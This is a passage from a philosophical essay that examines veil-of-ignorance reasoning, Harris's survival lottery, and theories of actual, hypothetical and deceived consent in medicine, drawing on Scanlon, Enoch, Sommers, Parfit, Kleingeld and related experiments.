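But the average may mislead us badly if we ignore exchange rates. Suppose one bag contains a 10,000-yen note and a 1-dollar note, and another contains a 5,000-yen note and a 100-dollar note. The average number printed on the notes is 5,000.5 in the first bag and 2,550 in the second. But if a dollar buys 150 yen, the average note is worth about $34 in the first bag and $67 in the second. The same problem arises when we average people's utilities. If one person's scale has much bigger numbers than everyone else's, a policy that suits her will have the highest average.

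Shentrup assumes that people are similar enough for such mistakes to be uncommon, and he points out that doctors compare patients' injuries every day. That assumption is good enough for comparing a broken leg with a paper cut, and for the six people on the tracks if they all stand to lose roughly the same thing. It helps less when people want very different things from life, which is when a preference-based theory of rightness most needs a common scale.

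### A fair chance

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised an objection that applies even when we can compare people perfectly. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a medicine, and two patients, Ann and Bob, need it equally. She can give it to Ann or toss a coin. Someone with an equal chance of being Ann or Bob has a 1/2 chance of getting the medicine either way, so Harsanyi's chooser doesn't care which the doctor does. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance. If Ann would benefit even slightly more than Bob, Harsanyi's chooser prefers giving it to her without a toss.

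Broome answers by counting unfairness as a harm to Bob. Bob is worse off if the doctor passes him over without giving him a chance than if he loses a fair toss, and including this harm makes the toss the better option. A preference theorist can say the same as long as informed people mind being passed over. But if Bob minds only because he believes it is unfair, his preference depends on a moral belief, and the theorist can't use that preference to explain what makes the belief true without arguing in a circle.

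Giving everyone an equal chance can also mean that fewer people survive. Some egalitarian philosophers would toss a coin to decide whether a lifeboat should go to one person or to five, so that everybody has a 1/2 chance of rescue. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of public attitudes to rationing, the overwhelming majority of respondents sent the boat to the five. Six selfish people would make the same choice if they didn't yet know which of them would be alone, because it would give each of them a 5/6 chance of rescue instead of 1/2.

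### Experiments behind the veil

Psychologists have tested whether thinking behind the veil changes people's moral judgements. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) ran seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with a total of 6,261 participants. Participants first considered a dilemma as if they didn't know which of the people affected they would be, and reported what they would want for themselves. They then judged an ordinary version of the same dilemma. The simplest control groups judged only the ordinary version.

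In one dilemma, pushing a man off a footbridge would kill him but stop a trolley about to hit five others. Most people ordinarily reject pushing him, but participants who had first imagined an equal chance of being each of the six were more willing to approve. The exercise had similar effects on judgements about a hospital dilemma in which, as The Ladders describes it, taking oxygen from one patient would save nine. It also affected judgements about self-driving cars and a real decision about which of two charities should get a donation.

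The exercise involves arithmetic and imagining other people's situations, and either might have caused the change. To check, Huang and colleagues described a car that could swerve into a wall, killing its passenger, or carry on and kill nine pedestrians. One group imagined a 1/10 chance of being the passenger and a 9/10 chance of being a pedestrian. The control group did the same exercise with the odds reversed, which took as much arithmetic but didn't give the ten people equal weight. The first group then gave more utilitarian answers than the control group, which suggests that the impartial odds were responsible.

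Members of the team later extended the result to ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, and repeated that experiment with a larger sample. In the scenario, a hospital has one ventilator left when a 65-year-old arrives, just before a 25-year-old. Either would live to 80 if saved. Of the 1,256 participants in the larger experiment, 61% of those who had done the exercise thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53% of those who hadn't. Older participants were less likely than younger ones to accept this if they hadn't done the exercise, but age made no detectable difference among those who had. The average effect is modest, but the exercise seems to have reduced bias linked to participants' own age.

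Other versions of the veil have produced different results. *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments* (Paulo and Pölzler, 2020) describes experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which groups chose a principle for distributing income. Most chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, and none chose Rawls's principle of favouring the worst off. In the five studies in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2,508 participants chose a rule for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who didn't know their position in the group were more likely than those who did to want it to help the worst off first.

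Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, gave 239 Italian participants three options for a self-driving car with one passenger and three pedestrians in its path. The utilitarian option gave one person a 1% chance of surviving and the other three 99%. The maximin option gave them chances of 42%, 38%, 38% and 90%. Participants chose first behind a thick veil like Rawls's, which hid whose chances were whose, and then behind a thinner one based on Harsanyi, which showed whose chances were whose but not which person the participant would be. The researchers expected more support for maximin behind the thick veil but found the opposite. Behind the thick veil, 63.6% chose the utilitarian option and 32.6% maximin, compared with 51.9% and 41.8% behind the thin one. Because everybody saw the thick veil first, the researchers concluded that the order in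 which people receive information probably matters.

These answers are difficult to reconcile with Shentrup's claim that people observably maximise their expected utility. Someone equally likely to be any of the four has a 74.5% chance of surviving under the utilitarian option and a 52% chance under maximin. Caution can't explain a preference for maximin, because a cautious person who wants to live also prefers the higher chance of survival. Some participants may have misunderstood the odds. They were asked which manoeuvre was most appropriate, so they may also have been thinking about fairness as well as their own survival.

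Bruno and colleagues also report the criticism that, in the earlier car experiment, a 9/10 chance of being a pedestrian gives participants a selfish reason to save the pedestrians. It does, but Harsanyi's argument is supposed to work this way. If participants instead had a 1/2 chance of being the passenger and a 1/2 chance of being one of the nine pedestrians, the passenger would get nine times as much weight as each pedestrian.

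In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their findings give further support to consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results. Paulo and Pölzler say that for this to follow, the veil must make people more impartial, and irrelevant details, such as the wording or order of the questions, must not affect their answers much. If both conditions hold, widespread agreement behind the veil is evidence for the judgement people agree on. In 2020 they knew of no research on the second condition.

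Even if the veil meets both conditions, the experiments at most show that impartial judgements track what is right. They can't establish Shentrup's view that a selfish choice behind the veil makes something right. They are also weak evidence against someone who thinks it wrong to push the man off the footbridge. She already knew that pushing him would give each of the six a better chance if they had equal odds of being anyone. She objects that asking about those odds is the wrong question, and the finding that people who have just answered it are more likely to disagree with her doesn't address her objection. Greene told The Ladders only that the veil is interesting "if we think that it's good" when people promote the greater good.

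### Harris's lottery

The philosopher John Harris described a much less welcome use of the same reasoning in "The Survival Lottery" (1975). He supposes that surgeons have perfected organ transplants and two patients, Y and Z, will die unless one gets a new heart and the other new lungs. No organs are available, but those of one healthy person could save both. Under Harris's scheme, everyone has a number. When doctors have enough patients to save and no organs from natural deaths, a computer picks a suitable healthy person at random, and the doctors kill that person and use the organs.

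Suppose that in a country of a million people, 500 die each year because they can't get an organ, and that one healthy person's organs can save five patients. With the lottery, doctors kill 100 people a year and save all 500 patients, so an average person's annual risk falls from 5 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If people care only about surviving and don't know who they are, they will vote for the lottery as readily as the six vote for the lever.

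But real people know something about their health, and the more they know about themselves, the less they agree. Suppose that half the population has a 0.5 in 10,000 chance of organ failure each year and the other half a 9.5 in 10,000 chance, which still averages 5. The lottery gives everybody a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked by the computer. This doubles the risk of death for the healthy half, so they vote against it. Once the computer has picked a healthy thirty-year-old called Anna, no further information will make the scheme attractive to her.

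*Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) sets out two premises that explain why unanimity matters so much to preference theorists. One is that if an alternative is better for some people and worse for nobody, it is morally better. The other is that an alternative is at least as good for someone if she would weakly prefer it once we correct her preferences for things like poor information. Together they imply that an alternative is morally better if some people's corrected preferences favour it and nobody's oppose it. This covers Harris's lottery if people are ranking risks and none of them knows anything about their own health, because everyone then prefers the lottery. If they are ranking final outcomes, the premises don't apply, because Anna prefers the outcome in which she lives.

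### The utilitarian and Anna

A utilitarian has to approve of the lottery if it would do more good than any alternative, but she can argue that it wouldn't. People would be afraid of the computer, and some would stay away from doctors, though Harris thought we could get used to the fear, as we do to the risk of dying on the road. Officials might make mistakes or take bribes. Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, pointed out in 1977 that people would also have less reason to look after their health, since the lottery would protect the careless at the expense of the careful.

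The fear might not have to be very great to outweigh the benefit. If each of the 400 people the lottery saves on balance lives 40 more years, the gain is 16,000 years of life, or about six days for each of the million people. The lottery would do more harm than good if fear made each person's year worse by more than losing six days would.

That may well be enough to condemn the lottery in practice, but other people's anxiety is a strange reason for sparing Anna. A secret lottery would frighten nobody, so if officials could be sure of keeping it secret, the utilitarian would have to count the secrecy in its favour, though Anna would probably think it made things worse. Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences doesn't protect her either, because the patients bear her no malice and just want to live.

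### Principles no one could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon doesn't use the veil in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. To find such principles, we compare the objections that individuals could make to each candidate. We can't add up many small objections to outweigh a single large one. For example, a million people's mild enjoyment of a televised match doesn't justify leaving a technician to suffer severe electric shocks so that the broadcast can continue.

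Comparing losses one by one doesn't settle Anna's case, though Scanlon's test seems well suited to it. She will die if the lottery is allowed, and each of the five patients will die if it is forbidden. Their losses are equal, and Scanlon allows numbers to break ties when we can save either one person or several. To reject the lottery, he has to show that Anna's objection rests on more than the size of her loss. He could say that a principle allowing doctors to kill her gives other people control over her body, whereas a principle forbidding it only denies the patients a means of rescue. This is plausible, but Shentrup, who dismisses "reasonableness" as too vague to be a basis for ethics, would ask how anyone could measure that difference. Scanlon can reply that we often have to judge whether an objection is reasonable without being able to measure it.

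His test must also specify when people object. Ex ante, when people know only the average risk, no one has a complaint, because the lottery improves everyone's chances, but ex post, Anna has a serious one. Considering only ex post objections would forbid too much. Suppose a vaccine spares a million people a week of illness but kills one of them, whom nobody could have identified beforehand. Ex post, that person's objection is far stronger than any one person's objection to a week in bed, yet most of us think that doctors may offer the vaccine.

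Steuwer defends a version of contractualism, the type of theory Scanlon holds, that discounts a person's complaint only for objective risk, not for mere ignorance of what will happen. On this view, it seems to matter how the computer works. If its draw is really random, Anna had the same small chance as everyone else, so her complaint beforehand is small too. If it always picks the best tissue match, Anna may have been certain to die from the start, although nobody knew it. Her complaint then keeps its full strength. But most people would object to the random version too, so discounting for risk doesn't seem to explain what is wrong with the lottery. A more promising difference from the vaccine is that the doctors have to choose to kill Anna, whom they can identify, to use her organs. Many Kantians give this great weight, because the doctors seem to treat Anna merely as a means. Derek Parfit,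 whose own Kantian principle asks what everyone could rationally will, doubts that this is often what makes an act wrong.

### What a preference theorist can say

A preference theorist could accept the lottery. Shentrup's treatment of the trolley seems to commit him to accepting it, at least where people don't know their own risks and fear wouldn't outweigh the benefits. He could say that our horror at the lottery is another usually useful bias that misleads us here. But it isn't obvious that we should trust the vote behind the veil more than the horror. If the vote makes it right to kill Anna, many people will take that as a reason to doubt that such votes decide what is right.

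She could also point out that people may care how they die, and prefer a risk of dying from heart failure to a smaller risk of being killed for their organs. In the example, the lottery replaces 500 deaths from organ failure with 100 killings. If people thought being killed for their organs was more than five times as bad as dying of organ failure, they would vote against the lottery even behind the veil. This reply keeps the theory intact, and many people may well feel this way, but it makes the wrongness of the lottery depend on how strongly they feel. If they thought being killed was only four times as bad, they would vote for the lottery, and the theorist would have to call it right. And if they dread being killed this way because they think it is a terrible wrong, she faces the same circularity as she did with Bob and the medicine.

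The theorist might instead insist on full information, including whom the computer will pick. Anna then refuses, and a unanimity rule forbids the lottery. But Y and Z, equally well informed, refuse to let the doctors leave them to die, so the rule forbids that too. To break the deadlock, the theorist has to explain why Anna's refusal counts for more than theirs. The natural explanation is that it is Anna's body, but this appeals to a right she has regardless of what the others would prefer.

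The lottery could also be limited to volunteers, so that only people who have signed up can receive organs or be picked by the computer to give them. This comes closer to the six people on the tracks, because everyone who joins has a real chance of benefiting and has chosen to take the risk. Anna's case would then rest on permission she actually gave, not just on a vote she would have cast if she hadn't known who she was. But suppose she signed up at twenty, and when the doctors arrive ten years later she tells them she has changed her mind. Her earlier consent and her present refusal are both real, and we can't decide between them by asking what she would have chosen behind the veil.

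## The unconscious patient and the deceived patient: consent given and consent that would be given

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, doctors usually may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would benefit others and she had repeatedly agreed to it before. By that standard, Anna's refusal at thirty outweighs the consent she gave at twenty. But some patients can't answer, and others give an answer that depends on a mistake or a lie.

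Ruth is unconscious when an ambulance brings her to hospital. She will die without surgery, and she would agree to it if she were awake. Clara needs a safe operation today to avoid a permanent limp. She refuses because she has misunderstood a medical fact, and there is no time to convince her. She would accept if she had the facts right. Marvin is considering surgery on a painful ankle, but he won't have it if he has to pay for it. His doctor lies to him that his insurance will cover it, and Marvin agrees.

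If only actual consent counted, Marvin's doctor could operate on him even though he was deceived, and Ruth's doctor would have to let her die because she is unconscious and can't consent. If only the consent patients would give when fully informed counted, Ruth would get her surgery and Marvin would avoid the bill, but the surgeon could also hold Clara down and operate on her despite her refusal. Standard medical ethics follows neither rule, since it allows the operation on Ruth, forbids forcing one on Clara, and treats Marvin's agreement as invalid. Anyone who thinks that consent makes acts right therefore has to say which kind of consent they mean.

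Clara's case may also be a counterexample to the sufficiency claim. The operation affects hardly anyone but her, and she would choose it if fully informed. If it is still wrong to force it on her, then an act can be wrong even though everyone it affects would choose it if fully informed.

### No contract at all

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection to hypothetical consent in "The Original Position", an essay on Rawls. Rawls defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them behind the veil of ignorance. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all, even a weak one. Suppose a man would have sold his bicycle for £100 last week if anyone had asked. Nobody may take it from his shed today and leave £100 on the floor, because the decision to sell was his and he never made it.

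Fox's *Party to the Hypothetical Contract* (2014) says that social contract theorists have since concentrated on using hypothetical agreement to justify principles, and have shied away from explaining how it could bind anyone. A preference theorist can do something similar. Railton, for example, uses Lonnie-Plus to work out what is good for Lonnie, not to give permission on his behalf. This avoids Dworkin's objection, but it means that a surgeon who forces the operation on Clara can't defend himself by saying she agreed to it.

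*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) sets out a second objection. Ruth would agree to surgery for reasons such as wanting to live and having children who need her. Those reasons seem enough to justify operating. If they are, the fact that she would consent is only a by-product of what makes the surgery permissible. The objection parallels Socrates's question to Euthyphro about whether the gods' love is what makes something pious.

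Enoch answers with an example from science. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. Solubility may best explain what the substance does in the body, because any of those structures would have had the same effect. Similarly, Ruth might agree to surgery because she is afraid of death, because she loves her family or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the surgeon may operate whichever of these is her reason, then it matters that she would agree but not why she would.

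Enoch thinks this reply shows only that hypothetical consent could matter. He thinks it works well when we ask what Ruth would say if she were awake or better informed, but may fail when we ask what she would say if she were rational, because that can amount to asking what reasons there are for the surgery. This is less of a problem for theorists like Railton, who take rationality to be little more than choosing effective means to one's ends.

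### The salt and the transfusion

Enoch tests hypothetical consent much as he tested idealised wants, by asking whether it serves the purpose that made us care about actual consent. A thirsty man wants water to drink, so hypothetical water is useless to him. Whether hypothetical consent is just as useless depends on why we want consent.

Enoch answers that consent protects autonomy, which involves two separate concerns. One is sovereignty, or having the final say over something. Enoch's daughter sometimes holds on to the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. If he insists and she still won't pass it, she offends against his autonomy, even though salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments. The other is non-alienation, which means that a person's life and treatment are in line with those commitments.

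To illustrate non-alienation, Enoch imagines two unconscious patients who need blood transfusions. One is a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds, and the other is a man who is terrified of needles. Both would refuse if they were awake. Enoch thinks the doctors may treat the man. He is unsure whether they may treat the Christian Scientist, but he is confident that treating her is at least more troubling. We can't explain the difference by asking what the patients would say if they were rational, because we can suppose that both would then accept. Enoch's explanation is that her refusal is central to who she is. She wants to be someone who refuses transfusions, while the man might be glad to lose his fear.

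So the hypothetical consent that matters to Enoch is what a patient would say in conditions that bring out her deep commitments and filter out wants she doesn't identify with, rather than simply what she would say on waking. To test whether only these commitments matter, Enoch imagines a Christian Scientist who is just as devout as the firm believer but who, if awake, would lose his nerve and ask for the transfusion. He suspects that this patient's case differs from both the firm believer's and an unbeliever's, which would mean that commitments and hypothetical answers both matter. He admits that the right verdict isn't clear to him.

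Hypothetical consent can therefore serve non-alienation, but Enoch thinks it does not serve sovereignty. If the decision about the salt is his, what he would have decided in other circumstances makes no difference. He likewise says that no claim about what someone would have agreed to can override her refusal of sex. A dictator who ruled in line with everybody's deepest commitments would, in his view, still be a dictator. Enoch has since used the same two concerns to examine suspicions about actual consent, including consent given under unjust pressure.

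Ruth's hypothetical consent seems good enough because saving her fits everything she cares about, and she has made no decision for the surgeon to overrule, so sovereignty is hardly at issue. Clara, however, has made a decision about her own body. Her misunderstanding isn't a deep commitment, so the operation needn't alienate her from anything, but forcing it on her would take away her final say.

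Another of Enoch's examples seems to support the surgeon who wants to overrule Clara. A man is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unstable, and someone who doesn't share his language holds him back. Enoch thinks this may be permissible because the man would have agreed if he had known. Like Clara, he is unwilling only because he has the facts wrong. But he can still cross if he wants to once an interpreter arrives, so holding him back delays his decision, whereas operating on Clara permanently replaces hers.

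Marvin's case is harder. He said yes and got the operation, so in one sense he had the final say. But his doctor knew he would refuse if told the truth, and lied to get him to agree. Some Kantians would add that the lie left Marvin unable to consent to what his doctor was really doing. Sovereignty seems to require some protection from lies if it is to be worth having. But it can't require full information, or Clara's refusal wouldn't count either. Perhaps a patient needs to know less to refuse than to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a "no" to an intervention in one's body often stands even when the patient doesn't know enough to give a valid "yes".

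### Refusals that are bad for the patient

Clara is misinformed, but a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a transfusion may understand that she will die without it. Doctors respect her refusal too. The simplest explanation, that patients usually know their own interests best, can't be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that patients sometimes refuse treatment that everyone else thinks is best for them, and that they themselves thought best before they changed their minds. It also raises the possibility that algorithms will reliably predict which treatments a patient would be glad to have had. If doctors asked for consent only to find out what was good for patients, such algorithms would let them stop asking.

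Forced treatment would not always ruin the patient's life by her own standards. Some Jehovah's Witnesses believe that their religion forbids them to accept blood, but not that a transfusion against their will would damn them or damage their integrity. A forced transfusion might give such a patient a long and happy life, but it would still clearly breach the rules of consent.

Sovereignty explains this better, because a say that lasts only while we choose well isn't final. But it doesn't explain which decisions belong to the patient. She may refuse a kidney but can't demand the next available one ahead of everyone else on the waiting list, even though that decision may affect her life just as much. If autonomy is just the final say within one's own domain, we need something else to determine where that domain ends.

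A theory based only on idealised preferences has trouble explaining why doctors should respect informed refusal. The Witness's idealised self knows all the relevant non-moral facts, and whether any god has forbidden transfusions seems to be one of them. If none has, her idealised self probably wants her to have the blood, and her refusal would then have much the same standing in the theory as Lonnie's craving for milk. If a god has forbidden them, her refusal may count, but it would be odd if doctors had to settle a theological question before knowing whether to respect it.

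A defender can reply that the idealised self advises the actual Witness, who may wake up horrified at what the doctors have done. People also care how others treat them, not just about the results. Enoch mentions a case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. If we count such preferences, a theory based on idealised preferences can explain why doctors should respect most refusals.

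The reply protects Clara only if she would mind being held down more than she would mind the limp. Suppose avoiding the limp is worth 30 to her and avoiding being held down is worth 10. Her idealised self would then want the surgeon to go ahead. On this theory, Clara's refusal makes the operation a little worse for her but doesn't give her the power to forbid it. A theorist who wants her to have that power must count her actual decision, even if it is mistaken.

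### Tännsjö's defence

Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks utilitarians can justify roughly Western medicine's existing rules of consent. He takes the good to be happiness, but a preference utilitarian could use most of his argument. In *Utilitarianism and informed consent*, Tännsjö (2014) argues that doctors should often let patients refuse treatment because patients presumably know best what is in their own interest. Like Mill, he says each person has a privileged view of her own life, which she experiences from the inside and can't escape.

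Tännsjö had also appealed to trust, in *Coercive care* (1999). If doctors imposed treatment, patients might stay at home when ill or ignore medical advice. Eyal (2012), in *Using informed consent to save trust*, accepts that trust is important but doubts that it can support the requirement of consent as we ordinarily understand it. His main example is a patient asleep late at night with a drip in her arm. A nurse could add a powerful drug that the patient has refused. It would probably improve her life and leave no trace, and only the medical team would know. Nobody's trust would suffer, yet giving her the drug seems just as wrong at night as during the day.

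The utilitarian can say that such secrets sometimes come out, and that people would be especially alarmed to learn what doctors do when no one is looking. Eyal answers that this risk can't always outweigh the benefit of acting secretly, just as a clever egoist will sometimes find it worth cheating despite the risk of exposure. Suppose the drug would do the patient 10 units of good, the chance of discovery is 1 in 100,000, and a scandal would do 500,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 5, so the nurse should give her the drug despite her refusal. If a scandal would do 2 million units of harm, the expected harm is 20 and the nurse shouldn't give it, but because of the risk of scandal rather than because the patient refused.

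Eyal also imagines doctors who go along with a patient's misguided refusal of treatment solely to preserve trust in medicine. As they see it, they are abandoning the sick person in front of them for the sake of future patients they can't identify. We would normally say that they should respect her refusal for her own sake, and that forcing treatment on her would wrong her and not just the people who might later lose faith in doctors.

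Tännsjö's other argument, that patients know best, avoids this complaint but doesn't cover every case. It gives Clara's surgeon little reason to hold back, because he knows the fact she has got wrong. A utilitarian could still tell doctors never to make exceptions, on the grounds that they would make too many, and that is probably good advice. But then consent is only a useful rule, and a nurse who breaks it and turns out to have judged correctly has done the right thing.

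Tännsjö denies that his view conflicts with common-sense morality. Eyal thinks that either common sense or the argument from trust has to change, and he doesn't assume that we should keep common sense as it is.

### What people think Marvin agreed to

Marvin's story comes from a series of experiments in *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020). Sommers gave American adults short stories in which one person gets another to agree to something by lying about a condition that the second person insists on. Participants rated how far the second person had consented, from 0 to 100. The 97 people who read about Marvin gave an average rating of 67, and 35% chose 100. Most participants also said the deceived person had consented in stories about sex, a police search, a research study and the sale of a house with termites. The pattern held when Sommers gave all five kinds of story to a nationally representative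 sample of 252 people.

Participants might have meant only that Marvin said yes. To check, Sommers wrote two versions of a story about Sophia, who is about to have ankle surgery and could have a bunion removed under the same anaesthetic. She wants this only if her insurance will pay. In one version the surgeon admits that it won't, she refuses, and he removes the bunion anyway. In the other he lies, she agrees, and he removes it. The average consent rating among 101 participants was 8 when she refused and 42 when he lied. They also thought he deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes when he had lied (5.0 on a seven-point scale) than when she had refused (6.2).

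Another experiment, which compared lies with threats, found that people don't treat every "yes" as consent. A man gets a woman to sleep with him either by hiding that he is married or by threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret. She says yes in both stories, but the average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat.

Sommers concludes that most lay people think consent is compatible with deception and mean this in a morally serious way. The results for Sophia are less clear than those for Marvin. An average of 42 is below the midpoint, and when participants had to vote as jurors, 60% said the lying surgeon had committed battery, compared with 69% when Sophia had refused. That difference was too small to rule out chance. It seems safer to say that most people give some weight to agreement based on a lie but disagree about how much.

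Some lies seem to destroy consent. When a man impersonates his twin brother to sleep with the brother's girlfriend, the average rating falls to 26. To find out why, Sommers asked 604 people about a medical examination, a tattoo or a purchase. In the medical case, Brett volunteers to be examined in front of medical students because he wants to be useful. The professor either lies about whether the students will learn anything, or promises to examine Brett's abdomen and examines his ears instead. Participants thought the lie about the students mattered more to Brett, but that the lie about which body part would be examined did more to undermine his consent.

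Sommers infers that people ask whether someone knew the essential nature of the act, not whether he knew everything that mattered to his decision. This fits the results, but it is hard to say what is essential to an act. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, a 2023 follow-up, points out that the explanation will be circular unless researchers can measure "essence" without relying on ideas about consent. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, similarly find that for lay people, valid consent depends on having the capacity to make autonomous decisions, not on using it.

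Ordinary consent therefore seems to require much less information than informed preference does. Marvin knew that a surgeon would operate on his ankle, and many people think that is enough for consent. A preference theorist also has to consider the bill, because knowing about it would have changed his mind. Sommers criticises the ordinary view on similar grounds, because it applies one fixed standard of what matters and ignores what matters to the person choosing.

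But people who see consent in these stories still think the liar did something wrong. In an earlier version of the story about the married man, participants on average rated the woman's consent at 77 out of 100 and the wrongness of his behaviour at 85. They could likewise say that Marvin's doctor operated with consent but wronged Marvin by lying to get it.

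## The lying promise and the earthquake rescue: Kantian accounts of consent

A man who needs money borrows it by promising to repay it, though he knows he never can. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says that the man uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him" and so can't share the aim of the action. Samuel Kerstein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, traces much of the modern debate about using people to this passage.

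Marvin's doctor also got a "yes" by lying, and many people thought Marvin had consented. Kant's remark suggests asking instead whether Marvin could have agreed to what his doctor was really doing, which is different from asking what he would have preferred. Suppose the lender is rich and fond of the borrower, and would have given him the money if told the truth. On an informed-preference theory, there is little wrong with the promise unless the lender minds the lie itself, because the money ends up where he would have wanted it. On Kant's explanation, the promise still seems wrong, because the lender agreed to a loan, not a gift.

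The formula of humanity forbids using people *merely* as means, ignoring their humanity, by which Kant means their capacity to act on principles and set their own ends. It allows other ways of using people. A householder uses a mason to build a wall, and the mason uses the householder to earn money, but the mason knows what the householder is trying to achieve and has agreed to help. In the lying promise, the lender has no part in the borrower's real aim, which is to keep the money.

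Philosophers disagree about why the lender "cannot" agree. The lie may hide from him what he would be agreeing to, or he may have decisive reasons to say no. The main point may instead be that he hasn't agreed.

### Leaving people able to refuse

Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill think the liar wrongs the lender by depriving him of a choice. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) quotes Korsgaard's two conditions for possible assent, that a person must know what is going on and have some power over it. The lender doesn't know. If he saw through the promise, he could still hand over the money, but he could only pretend to accept the promise. A mugger's victim knows what is going on but has no power over it, because the mugger will take her wallet whatever she says. Korsgaard concludes that coercion and deception are the most fundamental wrongs we can do to others. On this reading,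 we needn't work out what the lender would have wanted, because even the generous lender had no chance to decide whether to make a gift.

Parfit objects that we can rightly treat people in ways they have no chance to refuse. Ruth, the unconscious patient, can neither accept nor refuse surgery, yet her surgeon does nothing wrong. Parfit replies on Korsgaard's behalf that nothing about surgery itself rules out consent, and that Ruth just happens to be unconscious. Lies are different, because a person who knows that someone is trying to deceive her won't be deceived.

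Parfit answers with a case he calls Deadly Knowledge. You ask a friend whether a certain man committed a murder. Your friend knows that he did, and also knows that if you learned the truth, you couldn't hide it from the murderer, who would then kill you too. So your friend lies. Parfit thinks that if your friend had told you the truth, you could reasonably have complained with your dying breath. Your friend couldn't have got your consent to the lie without making it fail, but Parfit calls this a merely technical problem. If people could erase particular memories, you could agree to the lie, forget the conversation, and then believe what your friend told you. Parfit says he would be "a moral idiot" to think the lie wrong only because you lack this ability.

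He makes a similar point about coercion. Before anaesthetics, patients agreed in advance that surgeons could hold them down, and most of us would vote for a law that forces everyone, ourselves included, to pay taxes.

Deadly Knowledge seems to refute the claim that deception is always wrong because of the kind of act it is. But it doesn't show that depriving people of a choice never matters. Your friend's lie is innocent because you would welcome it, as Ruth would welcome surgery, but most lenders wouldn't welcome the borrower's.

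Kerstein presses the objection with the case of a passer-by who gives CPR to a collapsed jogger. The jogger can't refuse, so a simple version of the possible-consent reading condemns the rescue. We could amend it to condemn only people who have made refusal impossible themselves. The amended version doesn't condemn the passer-by, but it also doesn't condemn a man who assaults a woman after somebody else has drugged her. It does condemn a husband who lies to his sister-in-law about his plans to stop her giving away his wife's surprise party.

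In another of Kerstein's cases, a passenger asks a taxi driver to take him to the airport, not knowing that a hypnotist has left the driver unable to refuse. Kahn, in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, replies that Korsgaard and O'Neill are concerned with the principle a person acts on, not with the condition of the person he uses. If the passenger would have found another taxi had the driver objected, he is acting on a principle that allows for refusal.

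This reply seems to help with the jogger and the drugged woman too. Unlike the attacker, a passer-by leaves room for a refusal as long as he would stop if the jogger told him to. The reply doesn't help with the surprise party or Deadly Knowledge, where the plan works only if the other person doesn't know about it.

The possible-consent reading may also permit too much. Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, points out that a radical altruist could agree to let surgeons kill him and use his organs to save five people, so consent to the act is possible. She argues that on Korsgaard's account, surgeons who did this to an unwilling person would not be using him merely as a means. Korsgaard could answer that these surgeons take organs by force, which leaves the victim no say. But then the verdict depends on how we describe the act, and the obvious way to choose the description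 is to ask whether the person actually agreed.

### Asking for consent that people actually give

Kleingeld thinks Kant had actual consent in mind. She notes that Kant first says the lender *doesn't* share the borrower's end, and only then that the lender *can't* share it. On her reading, the second remark explains the first. In lectures from the same period, Kant reportedly said that someone who makes a contract with a servant mustn't treat him merely as a means, and added, "He must also will it."

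On her account, we use someone merely as a means if we use them for our own ends without making this conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on their genuine consent. They must consent to being used in that way and for that end, and consent that comes from a lie or a threat isn't genuine.

An example from Kleingeld shows why the words about moral principle matter. A genocidal dictator selects subjects for dangerous medical experiments from the group she is exterminating. One of them, a convinced utilitarian, sincerely agrees because he thinks the results will help humanity. The dictator laughs, since she would have used him anyway. Kleingeld says she uses him merely as a means, just as she uses the others, because his consent plays no part in her decision. On this account, actual consent is necessary but not sufficient for treating someone as more than a mere means.

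Kleingeld has two replies about the jogger. Her original one is that a kind passer-by who gives CPR doesn't use the jogger at all, because the jogger's survival is the passer-by's end and CPR is the means. She blames the confusion partly on translators who have Kant forbid "treating" people merely as means, when his German verb means "using".

A passer-by might give CPR to a collapsed jogger only to become famous. In *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (2024), Kleingeld says that rescuers may presume that people who collapse want to live, unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as a living will. The passer-by might still be using the jogger merely as a means, because he doesn't care whether she would agree, but his outward act is what duty requires. He may not presume that she also agrees to his posting photographs of the rescue.

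Kerstein objects that a doctor may have to give an unconscious patient an experimental treatment as part of a study, because nothing else could save him. The patient hasn't agreed, yet the doctor doesn't seem to wrong him. Kleingeld answers that the doctor can presume consent to the treatment, but not to the study. Researchers can ask the patient about the study when he wakes up and remove his data if he refuses.

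This is sensible, but the presumption is about what the patient would want, so Kleingeld's account needs some hypothetical consent after all. She relies on it only when the person can't answer, so her account wouldn't let the surgeon overrule Clara.

Trivial uses of other people are harder for these accounts to handle. Kerstein gives the example of a woman who positions herself so that a man's body keeps the sun out of her eyes. She uses him without his consent, and Kant's prohibition allows no exceptions. She might presume that he doesn't mind, but even if he says he does, it is hard to believe that she wrongs him by staying where she is.

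### A life or a leg

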